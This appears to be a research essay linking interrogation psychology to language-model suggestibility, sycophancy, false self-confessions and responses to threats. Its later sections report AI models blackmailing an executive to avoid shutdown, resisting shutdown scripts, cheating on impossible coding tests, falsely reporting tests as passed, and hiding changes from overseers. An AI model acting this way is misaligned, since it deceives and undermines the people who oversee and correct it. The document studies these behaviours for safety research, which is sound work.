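The Icelandic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed a test of how easily questioning can influence a person. The examiner reads out a story about a woman who is robbed on holiday in Spain, then asks 20 questions about it. Fifteen are misleading. Ten of these invite the person to agree with something false, and the other five offer a choice between two wrong answers. *Yield* is the number of suggestions the person accepts. The examiner then tells the person they made a number of errors, however well they did, and asks all 20 questions again. *Shift* is the number of answers that change.

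Yield and shift measure different weaknesses. In *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of only 0.35 between first-round yield and shift among 560 German students who took a written version of the scale. According to Kassin and colleagues, yield is related mostly to cognitive factors, and shift to anxiety and self-esteem. If shift in people depends on anxiety, there is no obvious reason to expect it in a model.

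The German students changed fewer than two answers out of 20 on average, but Hein and colleagues also report that earlier online versions in English and Japanese produced more shift than the spoken test, in which the criticism comes from a person in the room. Written criticism, the only kind a text-based agent receives, can evidently be enough to make people change their answers.

A 2021 meta-analysis that Kassin and colleagues describe found that high scores were modestly associated with false confessions in experiments ($d$ = 0.33) and much more strongly in field studies ($d$ = 1.09), where it is harder to be sure which confessions were false. These scores describe only the person under questioning, and predicting a false confession also requires knowing the tactic used.

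Shift counts changes of answer in either direction, which is a drawback in studies of models. Someone who corrects a mistake on the second attempt looks as suggestible as someone who abandons a correct answer.

According to *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls*, Gudjonsson and Clark also proposed that people accept a suggestion only if they are uncertain of the answer, trust the questioner and expect to be able to answer. The uncertainty condition is fairly easy to test on a model.

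### Leading questions put to models

*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) already proposed "suggestibility" as a term for errors that a model picks up from false information in a prompt. It is one of several psychological labels the paper offers to replace "hallucination".

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, tested whether uncertainty makes a model more suggestible. They gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions, had it produce ten possible answers to each, and measured its confidence in every answer separately. If only one of the answers $c$ can be true, the confidence values $f(c)$ should satisfy

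$$\sum_c f(c) \le 1.$$

A model with no information about an actor might instead give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that it was 1990, for a total of 120%. Qwen's totals often exceeded 100%, and they were higher on average for questions it had answered incorrectly. This fits Gudjonsson and Clark's first condition, although a wrong answer is only a rough sign of uncertainty.

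The form of a question can matter even when the model knows the answer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a test in which a small model, Minerva-7B, was given 25 falsehoods, each phrased in five ways. The model answered wrongly in 18 of 25 cases when the question took the falsehood for granted, 3 when the falsehood was a stated premise, and 1 when it was put as an open leading question. It correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises. For example, "When did my March payment arrive?" takes for granted that there was a payment, while "My March payment arrived, didn't it?" asks about it. Gudjonsson's scale would count accepting the falsehood in either form as yield, but a forecaster would need to separate the two forms for this model.

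Larger models have the same problem. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), models that reason before answering failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of false claims when the question strongly presupposed them. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim, and in 57% of them the model had first expressed uncertainty in its reasoning.

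Making models more suspicious can make them less accurate. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) covers several methods for getting models to reject false presuppositions. All of them reduced accuracy on questions whose presuppositions were true, mainly because the fact-checking step rejected claims just because it couldn't verify them. Most questions people ask have true presuppositions, so overall accuracy fell.

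### "Are you sure?"

The nearest equivalent of shift is a model changing its answer after someone questions it. In their 2023 "FlipFlop" experiment, Laban and colleagues found that models often abandoned correct answers after a challenge as simple as "Are you sure?" But, as with Gudjonsson's measure, counting changed answers doesn't show whether the challenge did harm.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. After a challenge, it changes 24 right answers to wrong ones and 8 wrong answers to right ones. It has given up 30% of its right answers (24 of 80) and corrected 40% of its wrong ones (8 of 20). Its accuracy still falls from 80% to 64%, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

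Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, turns this into a rule. If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $k$ the share of right answers the model gives up (the *cave rate*) and $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects (the *correction rate*), then accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak.$$

A challenge therefore helps only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$, which is 57% in the example. The same condition can be written as

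$$\frac{c}{k} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The left side is the counterpart of the ratio for confessions. It divides how often the target gives way when it should by how often it gives way when it shouldn't. In the example the result is 1.33, but it would have to exceed 4 for the challenge to do any good.

Lee measured these rates by asking four small open models multiple-choice questions and objecting to their answers without giving a reason. The rates depended heavily on how much text the model could write before its final answer. In the table, a full reply is up to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), and a short one is up to 96 tokens for the Qwen models and 256 for OLMo.

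| Model and test | Right at first | Cave rate, short and full reply | Correction rate, short and full reply | Change in accuracy, short and full reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 66% | 8.4%, 13.6% | 12.3%, 43.2% | −1.3, +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 70% | 13.0%, 12.6% | 21.8%, 43.1% | −2.6, +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 86% | 3.6%, 3.6% | 21.3%, 49.6% | −0.1, +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 59% | 16.9%, 19.7% | 27.3%, 33.7% | +1.2, +2.2 points |

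When the Qwen models had room to think, they checked their work in response to the objection, and their accuracy rose. OLMo's gains were too small to rule out chance. The short reply limit mostly hid corrections and added few errors, which makes me doubt older results from models with little room to reply. However, even with full replies, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers in which it had at least 90% confidence.

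OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies by conceding that the user was right, but in its full replies it abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. A rater who looked only for concessions would greatly overstate how often the model failed. Some of the prisoners Biderman studied also agreed to comply and then didn't.

These were small models facing a single objection. A user who keeps insisting on a particular wrong answer does more damage. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) includes a test of agents that already had all the evidence they needed. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. But gpt-oss rarely adopted the user's answer. With the user's claim present, it failed to answer 67 of the 468 questions it had answered correctly without it. It adopted the user's answer on 19 of these, declined to answer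 34, and gave a different wrong answer or no single answer on the other 14. Counting only agreement with the user would therefore miss most of the harm.

*PRISM-VLM* (2026), a test of 42 small models that handle images and text, separates the effect of repeated challenges from the effect of suggestion over three rounds. Of the answers that were right at first, 20.0% changed at the first challenge and 15.8% at the second, before the questioner had suggested any alternative. Another 17.7% changed in the third round, when the questioner suggested a false answer. Because 64.3% of the answers were left by then, about 28% of the remaining answers changed in that round, compared with about 20% in each of the first two. The suggestion may have had some effect of its own, but about two thirds of the changes came before it.

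If yield and shift are separate in models too, a model that resists one may not resist the other. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) provides some evidence for this from eleven leading models. The models' ranking when someone stated an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking when someone challenged the answer without offering one. This resembles the split Gudjonsson found in people, but it may have a different cause. The effects of a challenge also changed with its wording.

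### False confessions by models

Models also sometimes confess to things that aren't true of them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked three models 40 questions about each of four traits that none of them had been trained to have. The traits included inventing academic citations and slipping in favourable comments about the model itself.

| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
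|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing citations | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Steering answers to protect animals | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Praising only certain researchers' work | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Promoting itself | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

Each figure comes from only 40 questions, but the gap between Llama and the Qwen models is consistent. Llama models also gave more false confessions than Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models on 11 questions about deliberately underperforming. Llama 3.3 70B gave three and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave six, while the others gave none.

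Llama's answers depended on small differences in wording, and it said that it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". Its confessions are therefore poor evidence that it has either, and its denials may be no more reliable. Other researchers had trained a copy of the same model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers. That copy admitted to this on only 3 of 11 questions where "yes" was the true answer, and it also falsely claimed to have a secret plan to take over the world. We can't tell whether it was hiding its real objective or had no access to it.

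Nobody accused these models of anything or offered them a deal, so their false confessions are closer to those of the 6% of innocent students who signed when neither tactic was used. Researchers could adapt the cheating experiment to test whether interrogation tactics make false confessions more common. They would train one copy of a model to have a trait and leave another copy alone, then question both plainly, with accusations, and with sympathy. The trained copy must not also learn to deny the trait, as the models built by Cooney and colleagues did, because that would lower its rate of true confessions. From the rates of true and false confessions, the researchers could calculate the same ratio as Russano and colleagues and see which tactics make a model's admissions less trustworthy.

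### Wanting to leave, and remembering what happened

Even if a tactic had similar effects on people and models, the reasons would probably differ. Kassin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of false confession. People make *voluntary* confessions without police pressure, often to protect the real culprit. They make *compliant* ones knowing they are innocent, to escape the interview or get something such as a phone call or a chance to sleep. They make *internalised* ones after coming to believe that they may have committed the crime.

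People make compliant confessions because they want the interview to end. There is little reason to think that a model wants this, and no one has shown that ending a conversation brings it relief. A model may still give in because its training favoured answers that satisfied people, but then a confession brings approval instead of escape. Letting a model end the conversation at any time without answering could help tell these motives apart. That option should prevent many compliant confessions in people, but would make little difference to a model that was only trying to please.

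Internalised confessions, in which suspects come to believe they are guilty, seem closer to Llama's, but only in part. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother dying. He was innocent, but after hours of questioning, the police told him he had failed a lie detector test that they said was infallible. He began to doubt his memory, then said "it really looks like I did it", and later described cutting her throat. Llama's confessions also seem to include claims about itself that it can't check. But the police were undermining a memory that Reilly had of that night, and a model may have no memory of its training.

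This also limits the comparison with the cheating experiment, whose participants knew whether they had cheated. An earlier experiment by Kassin and Kiechel is closer to the situation of a model asked about its training. They accused innocent people of crashing a computer by hitting a forbidden key, which a person might do without noticing, and 69% signed a confession.

An agent questioned about its work in the current conversation usually has a record to check, which can help it keep a right answer. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found that Qwen3.5-27B resisted wrong advice better when its earlier worked solution was in its context, even if the text attributed the solution to someone else. A person's memory is supposed to help because it comes from their own experience, but for this model the written argument was enough. The earlier solution also made mistakes harder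 to correct. When the model's first answer was wrong, a short correct note fixed it 80% of the time without the earlier solution and only 23% of the time with it.

The letting company can check its bank statement and the agent's logs instead of relying on what the agent admits about the tenant's payment. The conversation contains no such record of traits that a model acquired in training, but researchers can often test the behaviour directly. For example, they can look up a model's citations to see whether it invents them.

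## Threats against a model that may not feel fear

Bullies threaten people's jobs, abusive partners threaten violence, and interrogators exaggerate the punishment a suspect faces. The tenant's threat to have the letting company's AI agent shut down by Monday is similar. People give in to threats largely because they are afraid, so it isn't obvious why an agent that may not feel fear would give in.

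### What fear does to people

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) describe fear as a set of changes in which attention narrows to the threat, decisions about it speed up, and the body prepares to act, usually by avoiding the danger or fleeing. Fear lasts longer than a reflex, so it can shape a whole episode of behaviour, and it fades as the situation resolves. This helps explain why a frightened suspect may sign a false confession just to end an interview.

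Before any of this happens, a person has to judge that the situation is dangerous, which psychologists call *appraisal*. A model could plausibly do that too. The later steps are more doubtful, since an agent has no body to prepare and rarely has anywhere to flee. But it might give too much weight to a threat and overlook other facts in its context. Researchers could test this by placing an important fact far from the threat.

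The effects of a threat would also last differently than they do in people. A threat stays in the agent's context word for word, so it can go on influencing the agent after the danger has passed. If someone deletes it from the context and the agent's notes, the agent keeps no trace of it.

Goldenberg and Gross argue that models lack the later steps altogether, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. I don't find this convincing, because even with a fixed structure, the weight a model gives to each part of its context depends on the text. They cite no measurements of whether a threat changes that weight.

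### Emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed evidence on appraisal comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid", "desperate" and "calm". In each story, a character felt the given emotion. They then recorded the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the network, as it processed the stories.

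If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation over the stories about emotion $e$, the pattern for that emotion is

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}.$$

Subtracting the average over all the emotions removes what the stories have in common. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed components that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. The pattern is more active on a new text the more the model's activations point in the direction of $v_e$.

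These patterns respond to the meaning of a text as well as to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user told Claude how much of the painkiller Tylenol they had taken, said the pain had gone and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" pattern was stronger when the dose was a life-threatening 8,000 mg than when it was a safe 1,000 mg, although the rest of the message was the same. Claude had evidently judged the situation to be dangerous, but the danger was to the user rather than to Claude.

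Fear patterns in other models also respond more to other people's trouble than to the model's own, except when the model is threatened with shutdown. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) measured these patterns in 25 open-weight models on 420 short conversations, scoring each conversation in standard deviations from the model's average. On fear, conversations about a user's suffering averaged +0.38, those in which the user mistreated the model averaged +0.16, and threats of shutdown averaged +0.70. On a separate pattern for pain, shutdown threats scored only +0.23, while gaslighting scored +0.85, the highest of any category. So the models seem to represent a threat of future harm differently from mistreatment that is already happening.

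Sofroniew and colleagues found that internal patterns like these produce behaviour modelled on that of people influenced by an emotion. They call this *functional emotions* and stress that it does not imply that Claude feels anything. They also found no sign of a lasting emotional state. The patterns follow whichever emotion matters for the current phrase, even if it belongs to the user or a fictional character, although Claude can look back at earlier text to keep track of its own.

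Other models have similar patterns. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied two small open-weight models. They found that the main difference between emotion patterns correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, peaking at 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation with ratings of intensity was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. They did not test whether the patterns affect behaviour.

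Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested the effect of removing eight emotion patterns from two small Qwen models that had to judge whether a text was positive or negative. On tweets, this lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more in one model and 1.1 more in the other than removing random directions, with the activations changed by a similar amount. On film reviews, no difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The emotion patterns themselves therefore had little effect, even on a task about emotional tone.

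### Steering blackmail and cheating

Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a pattern while a model works, which they call *steering*. They change each activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{v_e}{\lVert v_e \rVert},$$

where $n$ is the typical size of an activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the pattern.

Sofroniew and colleagues tried this in a blackmail test. An email assistant learns from company messages that it will soon be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The Decoder reports that the "desperate" pattern spikes while the model weighs its options. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* repeated the steering on Gemma 3 12B, and *Gemotions* repeated it on Gemma 4 31B, both open-weight models. The table gives the share of runs with blackmail. The rates for Claude are as cited by Goldenberg and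 Gross, who describe the steering as changing "desperate" and "calm" together.

| Model | Towards calm | No steering | Towards desperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, early version | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 67% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 86% | 89% |

The Gemma 3 experiment had only 15 to 20 runs per condition, so the rise to 80% amounts to two or three runs, but the fall to 13% is too large to attribute to chance. The experiment also checked whether the outputs were still coherent, because blackmail can disappear when a model writes gibberish. A push towards calm at twice the strength eliminated blackmail and left 73% of the outputs coherent, whereas random pushes of that size produced only gibberish.

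*Gemotions* overstates its results when it presents them as evidence that the patterns influence behaviour. The highest rate, 91%, came from weakening "calm". With 100 runs per condition, chance could fairly easily produce a range of 82% to 91%. The project notes that the high starting rate left little room for an increase, but there was plenty of room for a decrease.

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude on coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Peiris (2026) reports in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that strengthening the "desperate" pattern led to more cheating, but the model's writing stayed composed. Weakening the "calm" pattern also led to more cheating, with outbursts in capital letters and open statements that the model was going to cheat. An agent's calm tone is therefore poor evidence that no such pattern is influencing it.

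In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects on cheating in open-weight models. They built a pattern for "this task is going badly" from stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or merging code, none of which involved cheating. They then weakened different patterns in Qwen3.6-27B by the same amount while it worked on an impossible coding task.

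| Pattern weakened | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None, or a random direction | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| The task is impossible | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| The task is going badly | 39% |

Weakening "impossible" did hardly more than weakening nostalgia, which has nothing to do with the task. Desperation and "going badly" had clearly larger effects.

The "going badly" pattern also changed without steering. It grew stronger over the ten turns before Qwen cheated and afterwards fell almost to the level seen on solvable tasks. It stayed high in runs where Qwen kept failing without cheating. This looks a little like the time course that Goldenberg and Gross expect of an emotion, which lasts through an episode and fades when the situation resolves. But a simple running estimate of progress would behave the same way.

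Steering against the pattern also reduced cheating in Gemma 4 31B, from 42% to 20%, and in GPT-OSS-20B, from 18.7% to 4.0%. But in GPT-OSS, the pattern was just as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. On another test, where the instructions left it unclear whether copying a competitor's work was forbidden, steering made no difference to Gemma. The steering that reduced cheating was also about ten times larger than the pattern's natural rise before a cheat, so the pattern probably accounts for only part of the cheating without steering.

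### Emotions or situations

Peiris argues that these patterns may represent situations that people describe in emotional language, such as having few options left or working under close monitoring, rather than the emotions themselves. If so, steering the model with the "desperate" pattern changes its behaviour because it makes the model treat its situation as one with no way out.

Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. Its "desperate" pattern rose while it worked on an impossible proof, then dropped once it settled on a trivial trick. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" patterns rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks this fits situations better than emotions, because the model had achieved nothing to be satisfied about. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers, so I don't think this case favours either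 side.

The results on destructive actions are harder to explain in terms of emotion. Strengthening positive emotions made Mythos Preview more likely to take such actions, while strengthening negative ones made it deliberate before acting. "Paranoia" and "perfectionist" also restrained it, although perfectionism is a personality trait. Peiris suggests that both put the model in a careful frame of mind suited to risky situations. A pattern close to fear made this model less likely to do harm, which counts against the expectation that frightened models behave worse.

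*Breaking Bad*, which came out seven months after Peiris's critique, provides some evidence against it. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the "going badly" pattern into a part that 53 emotion patterns could account for and a remainder that mostly concerned the task. Weakening only the emotional part reduced cheating from 97% to 33%, while weakening only the remainder reduced it to 70%. The emotional part evidently matters more for this model and task. That doesn't refute Peiris, because the 53 emotion patterns may also carry information about situations.

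Peiris proposes a more direct test, which is to measure the emotion patterns in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done. In its report, Anthropic analysed these episodes with a different method and found patterns for concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion patterns stayed flat, monitoring a model for signs of desperation would miss some of its most dangerous behaviour.

### Shutdown and replacement

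The blackmail test comes from a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a version in which Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled a five o'clock shutdown. Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025) reports that models from several companies behaved similarly.

In this scenario, the model learns about the shutdown from emails and then makes a threat itself. Nobody threatens it to get something from it. The test therefore shows how a model reacts to danger, but not whether an agent would obey someone like the tenant. *PropensityBench* is closer to his case because its self-preservation messages threaten to replace the agent if it doesn't finish a task. Those messages did not produce unusually many failures.

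Schlatter and colleagues tested resistance to shutdown without blackmail. According to Thorstad, thirteen models worked on a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut them down. The table shows how often the three most capable models avoided being shut down and answered further questions.

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
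|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | Not given | Not given | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | Not given | Not given | 2% |

Thorstad points out that the models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt them. Much of the resistance may therefore come from conflicting instructions. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda explained to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system, which would hardly make a frightened person more cooperative.

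Newer Claude models do much better on the blackmail test. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the set of tests that includes it. The 22% in the steering experiment came from a version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released. But Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the scenarios Sonnet had been trained on.

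A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence about other threats. In a 2026 follow-up on simulated workplaces, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript.

### Threats, tips and anxiety scores

Some users believe that models answer better when threatened or offered money. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes an early test of tipping, prompted by a social media post, that added offers of between $1 and $1,000 to ordinary questions. In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tried both threats and tips on difficult benchmark questions. Neither generally had a significant effect on overall accuracy, although accuracy on individual questions could rise or fall considerably.

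This is good evidence that threats don't improve answers. It is much weaker evidence about whether threats make models break rules, because a benchmark question involves no rule to break and nothing to refuse. The coding experiment by Deaconu and colleagues suggests that threats can also make work worse, although the threat was only one part of their prompt.

In *Assessing and Alleviating State Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire for people, scored from 20 to 80. The model's average score was about 31 at first, 68 after it read accounts of traumatic events, and 44 when relaxation exercises followed those accounts.

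Calling this anxiety assumes too much, because the questionnaire asks the model to describe its mood, and a distressed answer is a likely continuation of several paragraphs about a traumatic event. The scores would be more useful if they predicted behaviour. To test this, researchers could give an agent the questionnaire in one copy of a conversation and a forbidden request in another, then check whether the agent complies more often when its scores are higher.

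### Three explanations of a threat's effect

Suppose the letting company's agent deletes the deposits ledger more often when the tenant threatens it with shutdown. At least three explanations are possible, and each leads to a different prediction.

The threat may activate a *functional emotion* such as desperation, which changes what the agent does. In that case, weakening the pattern should make the agent delete the ledger less often, even if it can still correctly explain what the tenant threatened and what would follow. *Breaking Bad* reports a similar result. With moderate steering, Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer before cheating. That experiment involved repeated failure rather than a threat, so someone still needs to test the intervention with threats.

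The agent may instead be making a *calculation*. If it is shut down on Monday, it can't finish the company's accounts, and losing the ledger may seem less bad. If so, the threat should stop working once the agent learns that another agent will take over the accounts, however furious the tenant is. A polite shutdown notice should work as well as an angry one if it would also leave the accounts unfinished. The resistance that Schlatter and colleagues found is consistent with this, since shutdown would have stopped the models from finishing their problems. The follow-up doesn't confirm it, because explaining the shutdown may only have made clear what the user wanted.

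The agent may also be *imitating* what a threatened character would do in a story. Kutasov and colleagues favour this explanation for the blackmail. They think Claude 4 took the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. Because its safety training had rarely involved tools, they think, it fell back on what it had learned from fiction about AI characters. If they are right, the agent's name and the style of the messages should matter even when the consequences stay the same. For example, the tenant's threat should work less well on a dull maintenance form than in a tense confrontation.

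Some evidence supports this prediction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. But the model also learned reasons to behave well from the documents, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to a change in the plots it expected.

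The Jerusalem Post reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that a scenario was real rather than a test. This seems to count against imitation, since an actor who knows the play is fiction would not do that. However, characters in stories also believe their world is real, so a model continuing a story might write the same thing.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Sofroniew and colleagues think models learn emotion patterns from human writing, so a model may imitate a desperate character by activating the pattern for desperation. An experiment could separate imitation from functional emotion by changing the agent's name and measuring the pattern. If a new name increased deletions without changing the pattern, imitation would have some effect that doesn't depend on functional emotion. Repeating the experiment with and without a successor to finish the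 accounts would also test the calculation.

### What "models lack fear" gets right and wrong

A more frightening threat won't necessarily be more effective against a model. No one has shown that a model feels fear, and some of the behaviour that fear produces in people seems to be missing. For example, models became easier to shut down after being told they would be wiped. Even strengthening a model's fear pattern may not cause much harm. When Tagliabue and colleagues strengthened the pain pattern in Qwen 2.5 models, the models chose to delete a user's photos, another model or themselves in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% when the pattern wasn't strengthened. A fear pattern of the same strength led to far fewer of these choices.

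Threats could still affect a model that doesn't feel fear, because it could calculate their consequences or imitate how people respond to them. Desperation also has a clearer link to blackmail and cheating than fear does. A calmer agent isn't always safer. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suppressed the "going badly" pattern very strongly, Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed when it had failed. People need some fear to notice danger, and an agent may need something similar to notice that its work is going wrong.

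Their results also suggest that the company may have bigger worries than the tenant's threat. They expect misconduct under pressure to be most likely late in a long run on a task the agent keeps failing, rather than in response to a single message. The full disk and the broken form, which nobody intended as threats, could therefore do more than the tenant's threat to make the agent delete the ledger.

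## Repeated demands on a model that does not tire

A model does not tire, so an agent that misbehaves late in a long run is not worn out, even if it resembles a suspect who confesses after a night of questioning. Suppose the tenant asks the letting company's agent 50 times to delete the ledger, and it refuses 49 times before giving in. Exhaustion could explain this only if the agent were a person.

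### What exhaustion does to people

Exhaustion is one of the eight methods on Biderman's list. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* (Krizan and Curran, 2024) reports that people who lose sleep react more slowly, avoid effort, feel more anxious and rely on mental shortcuts. A tired suspect may therefore confess just to end the questioning. Victims of violence often sleep badly too. In an analysis of more than 14,000 Australians, those who had suffered physical violence in the past year had a 16% higher probability of poor sleep.

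Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, directly tested how sleep loss affects confessions. They repeatedly warned 88 students not to press the Escape key during a computer task, and later kept half of them awake all night while the others slept. In the morning, they gave each student a statement falsely saying that the student had pressed the key. Half of the sleepless students signed it at the first request, compared with 18% of the rested ones. Those who refused were immediately asked again, which raised the totals to 68% and 39%.

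Even among rested students, nine of the 36 who refused to sign at first did so when asked again. Some of what looks like exhaustion in a long interrogation may be the effect of repeated requests.

Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, tried to separate fatigue from the pressure of deciding whether to confess. They asked students about past misdeeds. In one group, every denial brought 32 tedious questions, while frequent admissions could lead to a meeting with a police officer. A second group answered the same number of tedious questions, but their answers had no consequences. A third group had neither burden. Everyone then worked on unsolvable anagrams, and giving up sooner counted as a sign of reduced self-control.

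Across two experiments, the first group lasted 8.5 minutes on average, the second 10.0 and the third 10.9. Only the difference between the first and third groups was significant in the full sample, so tedious questions alone had no clear effect. But the questions were very mild compared with real interrogations. Heemskerk and colleagues cite an analysis of 125 proven false confessions in which the average interrogation lasted 16 hours.

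### Why a model does not tire

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a text. They don't change during a conversation, so the same network produces the first answer and the fiftieth, and only the context differs. If someone copies the whole transcript into a new session, the model should respond as it would have in the old one, apart from the randomness in how it picks words. By contrast, a rested person who reads the transcript of a 16-hour interrogation does not take on the exhaustion of the person who was questioned.

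A new session therefore starts without fatigue, but it may include text from earlier sessions. Shapira and colleagues used software that loaded files with the agent's instructions and information about its user into the context on every turn. If an agent wrote in its instructions that it had promised to delete something, the promise would still be there in the next session.

Repeated demands can still work on a model that does not tire, in at least three ways. They can give whoever is making them more chances to succeed, fill the context with earlier concessions, or put a lot of text between the agent's rules and the latest demand.

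### Repeated chances

If each request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $n$ requests succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each request has a 2% chance of success, fifty requests give a 64% chance of at least one success. Repetition helps the tenant by giving them more chances, even though the agent does not weaken from one request to the next.

The formula works best for fresh sessions with no shared notes, because then no attempt can affect another. Even then, $p$ has to be the chance that the particular request being repeated succeeds on a single attempt. If 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, the average success rate is 2%, but repeating a randomly chosen request fifty times still gives a 2% chance of success.

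Attempts within one conversation are not independent, because the model can see its earlier answers. Jordan found that an earlier refusal makes some models more likely to comply and others less likely. Later attempts also involve harder cases, because those in which the agent gives in easily tend to drop out first, as in *PropensityBench*.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, shows how far off the formula can be. Nine models judged borderline cases, such as whether a text was toxic, and then faced ten turns of pushback. The table covers cases with two possible verdicts. Its last column applies the formula to the average rate after one turn.

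| Type of pushback | Verdicts changed after one turn | Verdicts changed after ten turns | Expected if the ten tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 78% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 88% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 91% |
| Invented consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 98% |
| New challenges from another model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 97% |

In the first four rows, the models faced the same kind of challenge every turn, and repeating it added fairly little. In the last row, another model read the conversation and wrote a new challenge each time, and verdicts kept changing through the tenth turn. New arguments therefore seem to matter more than the number of requests. The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary cases, since the study chose difficult ones.

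There is also evidence that early attempts change the less firm cases and leave the firmer ones. Verdicts were more likely to change on items where the nine models had disagreed before any pushback (an average correlation of about 0.59 in magnitude). *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports a similar result in two-turn conversations, where agents that had followed a rule despite pressure in the first turn were more likely to keep following it in the second than agents that had faced no pressure. This may be because the cases where agents give in easily had already dropped out in the first turn, or because seeing their own refusal helped the agents refuse again.

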